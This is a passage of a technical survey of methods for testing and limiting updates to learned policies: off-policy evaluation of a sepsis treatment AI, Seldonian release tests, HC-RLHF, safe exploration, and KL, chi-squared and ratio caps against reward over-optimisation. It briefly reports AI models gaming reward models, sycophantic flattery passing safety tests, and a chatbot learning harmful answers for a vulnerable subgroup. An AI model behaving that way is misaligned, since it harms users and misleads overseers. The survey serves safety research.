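A treatment rule usually advises a doctor, who may ignore it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated such a system, trained on the records of 21,065 patients. On the records of another 6,928, weighted importance sampling gave the system an estimated advantage of 2.97 points over the original doctors (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). This average hid worse results in the cases where doctors most needed help, those where the possible treatments varied widely. In these cases the system's estimated advantage was 4.83 points smaller than in others, and it scored slightly below the doctors.

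Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six complex written cases and randomly assigned the form of the AI's advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated the possible treatments. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation and 47.1% of the time without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a similar but better treatment.

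Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do if followed exactly, so it can be a bad guide to what happens when people use the policy. The experiment used written cases and experts' ratings, so it doesn't show whether patients would live longer. No trial appears to have randomised patients to treatment guided by the AI Clinician or by Kalimouttou and colleagues' rule.

### From hospital records to chat logs

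Chatbot companies have an advantage over hospitals because a language model computes the probability of every token it writes, so they can log the exact denominators of their importance weights. Hospitals have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each dose, and the estimate depends on how they group patients. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

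Logged probabilities also remove hidden confounding from the choice of reply. A doctor may act on something missing from the record, but a model's reply depends only on its input and a random draw. If the company saves the sampling settings and the whole input, including system prompts and memories, the log resembles a small randomised experiment.

The disadvantage is that users choose whether to leave feedback, and few do. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 4% of the 400 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The company receives 6 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, so measured approval is 27% when the true rate is 60%. If an update makes dissatisfied users half as likely to press thumbs-down, measured approval rises to 43% although nobody is happier.

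Importance weights can't correct this because they adjust only the mix of replies, not the mix of people who react. The company could also weight each reaction by how rarely such users react, but that rate depends on their satisfaction, which the company doesn't know for users who stayed silent. A limit like Kallus and Zhou's would at least make the uncertainty explicit. If satisfied users could be up to four times as likely to react as dissatisfied ones, or the reverse, 6 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from 9% to 60%.

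Language models also have far more options. Choosing among 25 actions at each of 13 steps gives about $10^{18}$ possible courses of sepsis treatment, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. Two replies can mean the same thing in different words, but the weights treat them as unrelated actions.

For these reasons, the companies described earlier have mostly avoided importance weighting. Cursor collects fresh data from each new version. Meta's heart model predicts how users would react to new replies, much like the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate but without the correction. OpenAI has a new model rewrite the last reply in recent conversations and checks the results for known faults.

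Importance weighting should work better for the smaller decisions around a language model, such as which of a handful of models OpenAI's router chooses or whether Cursor's Tab shows a suggestion. If such a system sometimes chooses at random and logs the probabilities, a few thousand records could be enough to compare policies. The company would still need a rule for deciding whether to release a policy, given the estimate and its margin of error.

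## A safety test before release, from insulin dosing to language models

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a procedure for deciding whether an off-policy estimate is strong enough evidence to approve a new policy. The developer chooses a minimum level of performance, often that of the baseline policy, and a tolerable error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. An algorithm searches past records for a better policy, then tests it on records not used in the search. It returns the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is above the minimum. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline policy stays in use.

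### Why the test needs its own data

Thomas and colleagues used one fifth of the records for the search and four fifths for the test. Using the same records for both would make bad policies far too likely to pass. Suppose a developer tests 100 policies that are all slightly worse than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances were independent, at least one policy would pass more than 99% of the time. If the developer must choose a single candidate before the test, the chance of a false pass stays at 5%.

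The search looks for the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the safety test, because a high-performing policy that is too uncertain to pass would only produce "no solution found".

The test estimates the candidate's performance using importance weights and subtracts a margin of error. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the margin. The first makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, but it is so cautious that it made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials, although a 5% error rate was allowed. Student's t-test and the bootstrap (which repeatedly resamples the data) need fewer records but rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe". In a simulated driving task, the first method could safely improve the policy with 900 recorded attempts, while the bootstrap sometimes needed as few as 50. Across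 all the experiments, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time.

The guarantee covers only one round of testing. Over $k$ rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as $k\delta$ (Thomas, 2017, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*).

Much also depends on how performance is defined. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes using these tests at Adobe on systems that choose advertisements, with a reward of 1 whenever a user accepts a recommendation. A policy counts as "safe" there if it doesn't lose clicks, so one that gained clicks by misleading people would easily pass.

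### Defining the harm separately

In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, separated the harm from the goal. They call their framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. An algorithm can pursue any objective, but it must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures harm, where any value above zero is unacceptable. "No solution found" counts as zero because the baseline policy is assumed to be acceptable. The developer needs to know how to recognise harm in a record, but not which policies cause it. For example, $g$ could be the rate of harmful outcomes under the new policy minus the rate under the old one.

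The more common approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, as Meta did in effect by giving safety a fixed weight, but nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students and measured how much the predictions favoured men over women. With no penalty, the gap was 0.28 grade points. A small penalty reduced it only to 0.26, and one ten times as large reduced it to 0.04. The Seldonian method let them set the limit directly, at 0.05, though its predictions were slightly less accurate.

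The guarantee is that each attempt has at most a 5% chance of releasing a harmful policy, counting attempts that end in "no solution found". The share of released policies that are harmful can be much higher. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts, and 900 of the candidates are harmful. If 5% of those pass the test, the company releases 45 harmful policies. If half of the 100 safe candidates pass, it releases 50 safe ones. Harmful releases then make up only 4.5% of attempts but 47% of releases. A company whose training often produces harmful candidates therefore needs a much smaller $\delta$.

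Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework can't prevent harms that nobody thought to define. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would still have passed a Seldonian test built from OpenAI's April 2025 launch criteria.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes must inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, and too much can cause confusion, coma or death within hours. A simple dose calculator uses the formula

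$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR},$$

where $CF$ and $CR$ are numbers that doctors adjust for each patient. Say a patient has a blood sugar of 158 mg/dL, a target of 108 and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. With $CF=50$ and $CR=10$, the dose is 1 + 6 = 7 units. Changing $CR$ to 8 raises it to 8.5.

Thomas and colleagues used an algorithm to find better insulin dosing values from a patient's daily records. They tested it in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials, with a simulated patient who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. They measured harm by how much low blood sugar the patient had, giving especially heavy weight to dangerous lows. The algorithm could change the treatment only if the data gave enough confidence that the change would not increase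 this harm.

They ran 200 trials and compared the results with those of a standard algorithm that chose the policy with the best estimated reward. That reward already penalised low blood sugar, yet the standard algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it improved the treatment only once it had one to five months of records.

There were only a few candidate policies, so the algorithm could test all of them on the same data by applying a stricter test to each. With five candidates, for instance, allowing each a 1% chance of error keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%. The algorithm used t-tests, which makes the guarantee approximate.

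This guarantee was for one simulated patient and was based on that patient's own records, whereas most trials show that a treatment works on average across many patients. The method also worked on the simulator's other nine adults. But the guarantee depends on future days resembling past ones, and a real patient might fall ill or take up running. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle, not a treatment ready for use.

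### Testing a language model's replies

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, with a method called HC-RLHF (high-confidence reinforcement learning from human feedback). A developer can have the candidate model write new replies to saved prompts, so the test doesn't need importance weights. But the developer has no direct measurement like a blood sugar reading, so a second model, the cost model, has to estimate how harmful each reply is.

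The cost model learns from pairs of replies in which people have marked the more harmful one. A separate reward model learns about helpfulness in the same way. Training then maximises the helpfulness score, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau.$$

$C$ is the cost of a reply, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are its average and standard deviation in a batch, and $\tau$ is the limit. The term with $K(\delta)$ makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic. A model whose true average cost was exactly at the limit would fail the later test 90% of the time at $\delta=0.1$, so training has to bring the average cost below the limit.

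The finished model then answers $m$ held-out prompts. It passes if

$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ comes from Student's distribution. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 6. With 4,000 prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound is −0.08 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts the bound is +0.04, and the developer gets "no solution found" for the same model.

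Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, at $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe by the cost model's scores. This is consistent with the guarantee but only weak evidence for it, since a method with a true failure rate of 9.5% would have a 5% chance of no failures in 30 trials. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show that the test can catch an unsafe one.

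They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost constraint but no margin for error and no final test. Both methods met the limit when it was 0, −4 or −7. Only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12, but they ran only one trial at each limit. GPT-4 judged replies to 100 prompts and found HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It found them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, which is borderline evidence of a real difference in harmlessness.

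### What the cost model leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores. If the cost model rates flattering replies as harmless, a model that constantly flatters users will pass, however many prompts the test uses.

Even the limit of zero has limited meaning, because the cost model trains on differences between replies' scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged but could make every candidate fail. Safe RLHF adds terms that push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out.

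An average can also hide a small number of very harmful replies. If 98% of replies have a harm score of −1 and the other 2% have a score of +20, the average is −0.58, and the model passes a limit of zero. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned this pattern when 2% of its simulated users rewarded harmful answers. A developer could make such a model less likely to pass by limiting the share of replies above some level of harm.

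The proof also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that prompts may shift as language changes or as people look for ways around the safeguards. When a model learns from live feedback, an update can also cause the shift. If a chatbot becomes warmer, more people may bring it their personal troubles, and a test on last month's prompts will contain too few of those conversations.

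### How many conversations are enough?

For a yes-or-no harm, such as encouraging a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a developer can simply count. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

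A thousand conversations without harm therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of harmful ones. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 harmful conversations.

| What the developer wants to show | Harm-free conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Harm in under 1% of conversations | 300 |
| Harm in under 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Harm in under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
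| Harm in under 0.1% for a group that makes up 2% of users | 150,000 |
| Harm in under 0.1% for a group that makes up 1 in 300 users | 900,000 |

The last two rows are for a test in which the developer samples users at random and each group has a proportional share of the conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, only about 20 of 1,000 test conversations will be theirs. If none of those 20 shows harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm for that group is about 14%. The study of Claude conversations described earlier found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At that rate, the test would include about three such conversations, and the bound would be 63%.

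A developer who can identify the group can test it directly, and 3,000 of its conversations are enough to show a rate under 0.1%. This works for users who mention a bereavement, but not for users distinguished by a hidden cue, like the favourite colour in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

These sample sizes are the minimum, because a model fails the test if even one conversation is harmful. A model that causes harm in 1 in 200,000 conversations is twice as safe as a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires, but it would fail the 300,000-conversation test 78% of the time. Allowing one harmful conversation would make such a model less likely to fail, but it would raise the number of conversations needed to about 474,000.

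The t-test is unsuitable for rare harms of this kind. If none of the conversations contains harm, the standard deviation is zero and so is the upper bound, so the test would certify a model as perfectly safe after two conversations. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues suggest as an alternative, stays valid whatever the data look like, but it would take about 15 billion harm-free conversations to certify a rate under 1 in 100,000. Counting gives a much better bound because it uses the fact that each conversation either contains the harm or doesn't.

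Labeling 300,000 conversations also requires an automated judge. If the judge misses half of the harmful ones, finding none shows only that their rate is under 2 in 100,000. False alarms are easier to handle, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would leave about 30 for people to check.

### Staying safe during training

A safety test of the finished model doesn't show whether earlier versions were safe. This matters when people must react to each version for training to continue, as in Cursor's loop, but not much when only software sees those versions' replies.

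Methods such as HC-RLHF enforce their constraint by raising a penalty when the model exceeds the limit and relaxing it when the model is within the limit. The model can therefore go over the limit repeatedly before training settles. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out to keep every version within the limits. Their method maximises

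$$V_r(\theta) + \eta\sum_i \log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta)-b_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $V_r$ is average helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ is the average score on the $i$th harmlessness requirement, and $b_i$ is the minimum for that requirement. The difference $V_{g_i}-b_i$ is the safety margin. As it approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the model has an ever stronger reason to turn back. The strength of that push is $\eta$ divided by the margin. With $\eta=0.01$, it is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.01.

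The method learns directly from human feedback, without a reward model. At each step, people judge whether the current model's replies are acceptable and compare them with replies from copies whose weights have been changed slightly in random directions. These comparisons show which changes make the model more helpful or less harmful. The algorithm then cautiously estimates the model's margin from each safety limit and keeps the step small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half. With high probability, every version, including the copies, stays within the limits.

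This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The developer starts with a model that already meets every requirement with room to spare.
- People's judgements follow a known formula that links the chance of each answer to the true quality of the reply.
- The developer knows how sharply the model's behaviour can change when its weights change.
- Close to a limit, there is always some change that improves every requirement at risk.

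The assumption about people's judgements is the hardest to accept for a chatbot that learns from its users. A user who can't see that a booking failed will judge the reply acceptable, which makes the calculated margin wrong. The limits also apply only to averages, so a small group could still be harmed.

Another drawback is the number of human judgements required, which grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible policy. Halving the acceptable shortfall multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second by 32.

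Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they trained only eight added parameters and simulated the human judges. At each of the 300 steps, each of 256 simulated judges rated 1,024 replies for safety and compared 512 pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. That comes to about 157 million judgements, which at ten seconds each would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work.

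| | Log-barrier method | Adjustable-penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at the end (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Versions over the safety limit | None | 43.5% |
| Smallest safety margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |

The adjustable-penalty versions that met the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, still higher than the log-barrier method's final score. If nobody outside the company will see the intermediate versions, a developer would do better to train with the adjustable penalty and then choose a version that passes a test on new data. The log-barrier method is worth using only when the intermediate versions could hurt someone.

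### Limiting harm to individuals

An update can be better on average and still hurt many people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Their method decides who should get a treatment so that

$$\Pr\big(Y(\text{chosen option}) < Y(\text{no treatment})\big) \le \alpha,$$

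where $Y$ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. In other words, the chance that the policy leaves a new person worse off than no treatment would is at most $\alpha$.

Nobody can observe how the same person would do both with and without treatment, so the method relies on ruling harm out. Treatment can't have harmed a treated person who did well, and it couldn't have made things worse for an untreated person who did badly anyway. It might harm anyone else. The method estimates how risky treatment looks for a new person, compares that with the estimates for people it couldn't rule out, and recommends treatment only if few of them looked as safe.

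Jin and Egami applied it to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. They counted a belief score below 50 afterwards as a good outcome. Among the 667 people held back for testing, 27.4% of those who had the persuasive conversation scored below 50, against 10.0% of those who had a neutral one. These two figures alone are compatible with the persuasion harming nobody, or with it keeping as many as 10% of people from a good outcome they would otherwise have had.

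Jin and Egami used details such as age, politics and the strength of the original belief to estimate that treating everyone would harm at most 3.9% of people. With $\alpha$ set at 2.5%, their method treated 605 people, and the estimated harm rate was about 2.5%. The share with good outcomes fell only slightly, from 27.4% to 25.4%. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of about one percentage point, so treating everyone might also have met the limit.

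The method needs a randomised experiment, or a good model of either the outcomes or who received treatment. New users must also come from the same population as the users studied. A chatbot company can meet the first condition by randomly assigning users to the old or new version, but determining which users had a good outcome would be much harder.

The limit also applies to users as a whole, so an $\alpha$ of 2.5% would permit a policy that harmed every member of a group making up 2% of users. Jin and Egami explain how to apply the limit within a group instead. The company must then be able to identify the group and get enough data from it, and both are also difficult when counting rare harms.

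### Falling back when unsure

A release test can accept an update for some people and keep the baseline for others. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a policy abstain when the evidence is weak, leaving the decision to the baseline policy. Their algorithm finds the policy that did best on part of the data, along with others that did nearly as well. Where these policies choose different actions for a particular kind of person, the new policy can abstain. The combined policy must then beat the baseline in a test on separate data.

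Abstaining makes the test easier to pass, because users for whom the old and new policies make the same choice add no noise to the comparison. Suppose an update helps 20% of users and makes no difference on average to the rest, though individual results vary equally in both groups. If the new policy departs from the old one only for the 20%, the average gain is the same but the variance is a fifth as large, so the developer needs a fifth as many users to detect the gain.

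In simulations, Sawarni and colleagues compared this approach with the 2015 procedure and with simply testing the policy that had done best. Their approach kept mistakes at or below the permitted 5%. It found improvements more often than the alternatives when there were at least 1,000 records. With 500 or fewer, testing the best policy worked better.

The method handles only a choice between two options, so it could choose whether the old or the new model answers a user, but not how to write the reply. It also requires data without hidden confounding, in which every kind of person had a reasonable chance of getting either option. It doesn't help when the data strongly favor the wrong option. If the outcome is a thumbs-up and lonely users reliably reward flattery, all the near-best policies will choose the flattering model for them, so the new policy won't abstain.

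## Limits on how far an update may move from a trusted policy

Besides running release tests after training, a developer can limit how far training moves the policy from the baseline. This can protect people from harms that nobody thought to test for, as long as the baseline is safe and a small distance from it means a small change in harm. Whether the second condition holds depends on how the developer measures distance.

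### What a KL limit guarantees

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an updated policy has moved from the trusted one, and the standard training objective penalises it. Suppose a judge scores the harm in every reply from 0 to 1. If the updated policy is $K$ nats from the trusted policy, its average harm can exceed the trusted policy's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a similar bound for rewards that follow a bell curve, and the same steps work here. For any positive number $t$, the average score can rise by at most

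$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely scores vary under the baseline. For scores between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 1/2$ is always large enough. The expression is smallest at $t=\sqrt{8K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{K/2}$.

The bound allows a rise of 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, 50 points at 0.5 nats, and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer limits the rise at all.

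Published experiments move the policy much further than 0.02 nats. A simple way to optimise against a reward model is to draw $n$ replies and keep the one it scores highest, which moves the policy by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. Choosing the best of four replies moves it 0.64 nats, enough for the bound to allow a rise of 56 points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to the best of 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then the best of 60,000 (about 10). Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same improvement. Companies don't appear to have published the figure for a live chatbot, but if it is similar to these, the bound guarantees nothing. A KL penalty may still help in practice, but experiments would have to show that it does.

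### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known of those experiments. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

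With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the change in the gold score fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 4 nats and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

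Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Setting the penalty therefore means choosing a stopping point. The best one is the peak of the gold curve, which a developer can't see from proxy measurements alone.

Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

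More recent work connects the distance to the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues show that with $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

A budget well below $\log M$ wastes information, and one well above it risks over-optimisation. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters tested the effect of raising the amount of data, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's best results, although a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. On the predicted curve, 500 times as much data allows only about 1.4 times the gain.

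This gives a developer a reason to shrink the KL budget when an update rests on little feedback. But the comparisons in these experiments came from the same gold model that scored the outcome. When users reward flattery, more feedback makes the reward model better at predicting what flatters them, and the formula would allow a larger KL budget for training the policy to flatter.

### When a reward model makes extreme errors

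*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can also fail to make optimisation worthwhile when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Suppose one reply in a trillion exploits a fault in the reward model and scores 10,000. An update that gives such replies 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by 10, yet its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.02 nats. If one reply in $10^{18}$ scores a million, an update can raise the average reward by the same amount by giving those replies once in 100,000 times, and its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Neither update helps users, because the other replies haven't changed.

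The bound on harm still holds here, since harm scores between 0 and 1 can't be extreme. But a high reward at a small distance from the trusted policy doesn't necessarily mean the model is better.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for sequences that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the highest-rated of these 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the trusted policy but gain only about 0.03 in reward. They prove that a weaker KL penalty leads to better outcomes if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, but note that in practice the errors probably are related to quality.

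A chi-squared limit is one remedy. It squares each change in the likelihood ratio:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2.$$

In the example with one reply in a trillion, the ratio is a billion and the chi-squared divergence is about a million, so any sensible limit would block the update. The average of any score can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot \text{variance}}$, where the variance is that of the score under the baseline.

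The two limits also lead to different policies. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each reply's baseline probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward. Under a chi-squared limit, it multiplies by $r-t$, or by zero if the reward is below the threshold $t$. With $\lambda=1$ and $t=0$, the multiplier for a reply scoring 10 is about 8,100 times that for a reply scoring 1 under the KL limit, and 10 times under the chi-squared limit.

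*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits in this stricter family keep the rise in reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, and with attacks on a reward model, the stricter limits kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did. Zhang, Li and colleagues agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds a chi-squared penalty into a method like DPO.

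Extreme scores are probably not the main danger with thumbs and hearts, because a classifier that predicts the chance of a heart can't output more than 1, and a bounded reward prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. Flattery is an ordinary error that can recur in thousands of conversations without an extreme score in any of them.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

KL and chi-squared penalties apply with equal force in situations where the developer has ample evidence and in ones where it has almost none. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, made the limit depend on the evidence. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often the records contain each action $a$ in each situation $s$. If the count $N(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N_{\min}$, the new policy must copy the baseline:

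$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever } N(s,a)<N_{\min}.$$

The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action has the best estimated result.

Imagine a support chatbot that faces two kinds of question and has three ways to respond, with a threshold of 100 records.

| Question | Response | Baseline | Records | Success in records | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Answer | 50% | 500 | 60% | 0% |
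| Billing | Ask for details | 30% | 300 | 80% | 100% |
| Billing | Pass to staff | 20% | 200 | 70% | 0% |
| Mixing medicines | Answer | 4% | 20 | 95% | 4% |
| Mixing medicines | Ask for details | 56% | 280 | 70% | 0% |
| Mixing medicines | Pass to staff | 40% | 200 | 80% | 96% |

A standard algorithm would always answer the question about medicines, because 19 of the 20 recorded answers succeeded. But 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of 75%, which would be worse than passing the question to staff. SPIBB leaves the probability of answering at 4% and improves the rest of the policy.

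With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

$$\frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{the estimated improvement},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions. In the chatbot example, with $\delta=5\%$ and no later rewards, the first term is 1.48, more than the worst possible loss of 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 22,000 records. With the AI Clinician's 750 states, 25 doses and discount of 0.99, bringing it down to 10 points on the scale from −100 to 100 would take about 17 billion records of a dose in a state. Laroche and colleagues accordingly treat the threshold as a setting to tune. SPIBB outperformed rival methods in their simulations, both on average and in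 its worst runs, but the formula doesn't certify realistic thresholds.

They also tried a looser rule, under which the new policy may give a poorly recorded action less probability than the baseline does, but never more. This rule loses the formal guarantee, yet it was safer than the original in their tests, probably because it lets the policy abandon an action that looks bad without waiting for proof. In the example, the chatbot could stop answering questions about medicines if the first 20 answers had gone badly.

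Later researchers made the threshold gradual. They limited the total change allowed in each situation and counted changes to actions with fewer records more heavily, so the policy can move a little on moderate evidence. Others estimated the baseline's probabilities from the records when nobody knew them exactly, as in hospitals.

Counting doesn't work for free text because nearly every conversation is unique, so almost every count is zero or one and the rule would prevent all learning. Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a neural network by using pseudo-counts, which estimate how much of the data resembles a given situation. A chatbot developer could do something similar by grouping conversations by topic, or by applying the rule only to broad choices such as whether to answer, ask or refuse. The weak point is the measure of resemblance, which might group a gambler in crisis with thousands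 of people asking about betting odds. The records would then look plentiful even though they contain hardly any evidence about the person at risk.

### Why a cap on ratios suits rare harms

A likelihood-ratio cap is simpler. It requires that no reply become more than, say, five times as likely as it was under the baseline. The total probability of all the replies that would cause some harm then can't grow more than fivefold either, so a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 stays within 5 in 10,000.

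Zhang and colleagues explain that KL, chi-squared and ratio caps belong to one family. On a common scale, the distances are $\mathrm{KL}$, $\log(1+\chi^2)$ and the logarithm of the largest ratio, and for any given update each is at least as large as the one before. The table shows how common a harm that starts at 1 in 10,000 could become if a developer set each limit at the same point on that scale.

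| Limit | Set at 0.02 | Set at 1.61 (the logarithm of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 63 in 10,000 | 2,340 in 10,000 |
| Chi-squared | 15 in 10,000 | 201 in 10,000 |
| Largest ratio | 1.02 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

KL divergence is poor at limiting rare harms because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the updated policy and under the trusted one, so making a very rare reply 60 times as likely adds little to the average. A cap on the ratio limits how much more likely any set of replies can become, so it protects even against harms that no one has defined. To certify by sampling that harm occurs in at most 5 in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need about 6,000 harm-free conversations and a judge that recognised the harm.

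If the cap holds in every conversation, it also protects small groups of users, which a limit on average KL does not. An average of 0.02 nats could mean no change for 98% of users and a shift of 1 nat for the other 2%. A shift that large could raise the rate at which the chatbot encourages those users' bad habits from 10% to 69%. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, harmful behavior was similarly concentrated in a small group of users.

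### Choosing the cap from a safe policy's logs

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose the cap. The developer states how much harm is tolerable, and the method uses logs from a safe policy to find a cap that should keep harm within that limit. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use held-out records to set a threshold with a guarantee about the next case.

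For a cap $\beta$, the capped policy is

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\}}{\psi(\beta)},$$

where dividing by $\psi(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take three possible replies and a cap of 5.

| Reply | Safe policy | New policy | After capping | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 29% | 40% | 40% | 53.3% |
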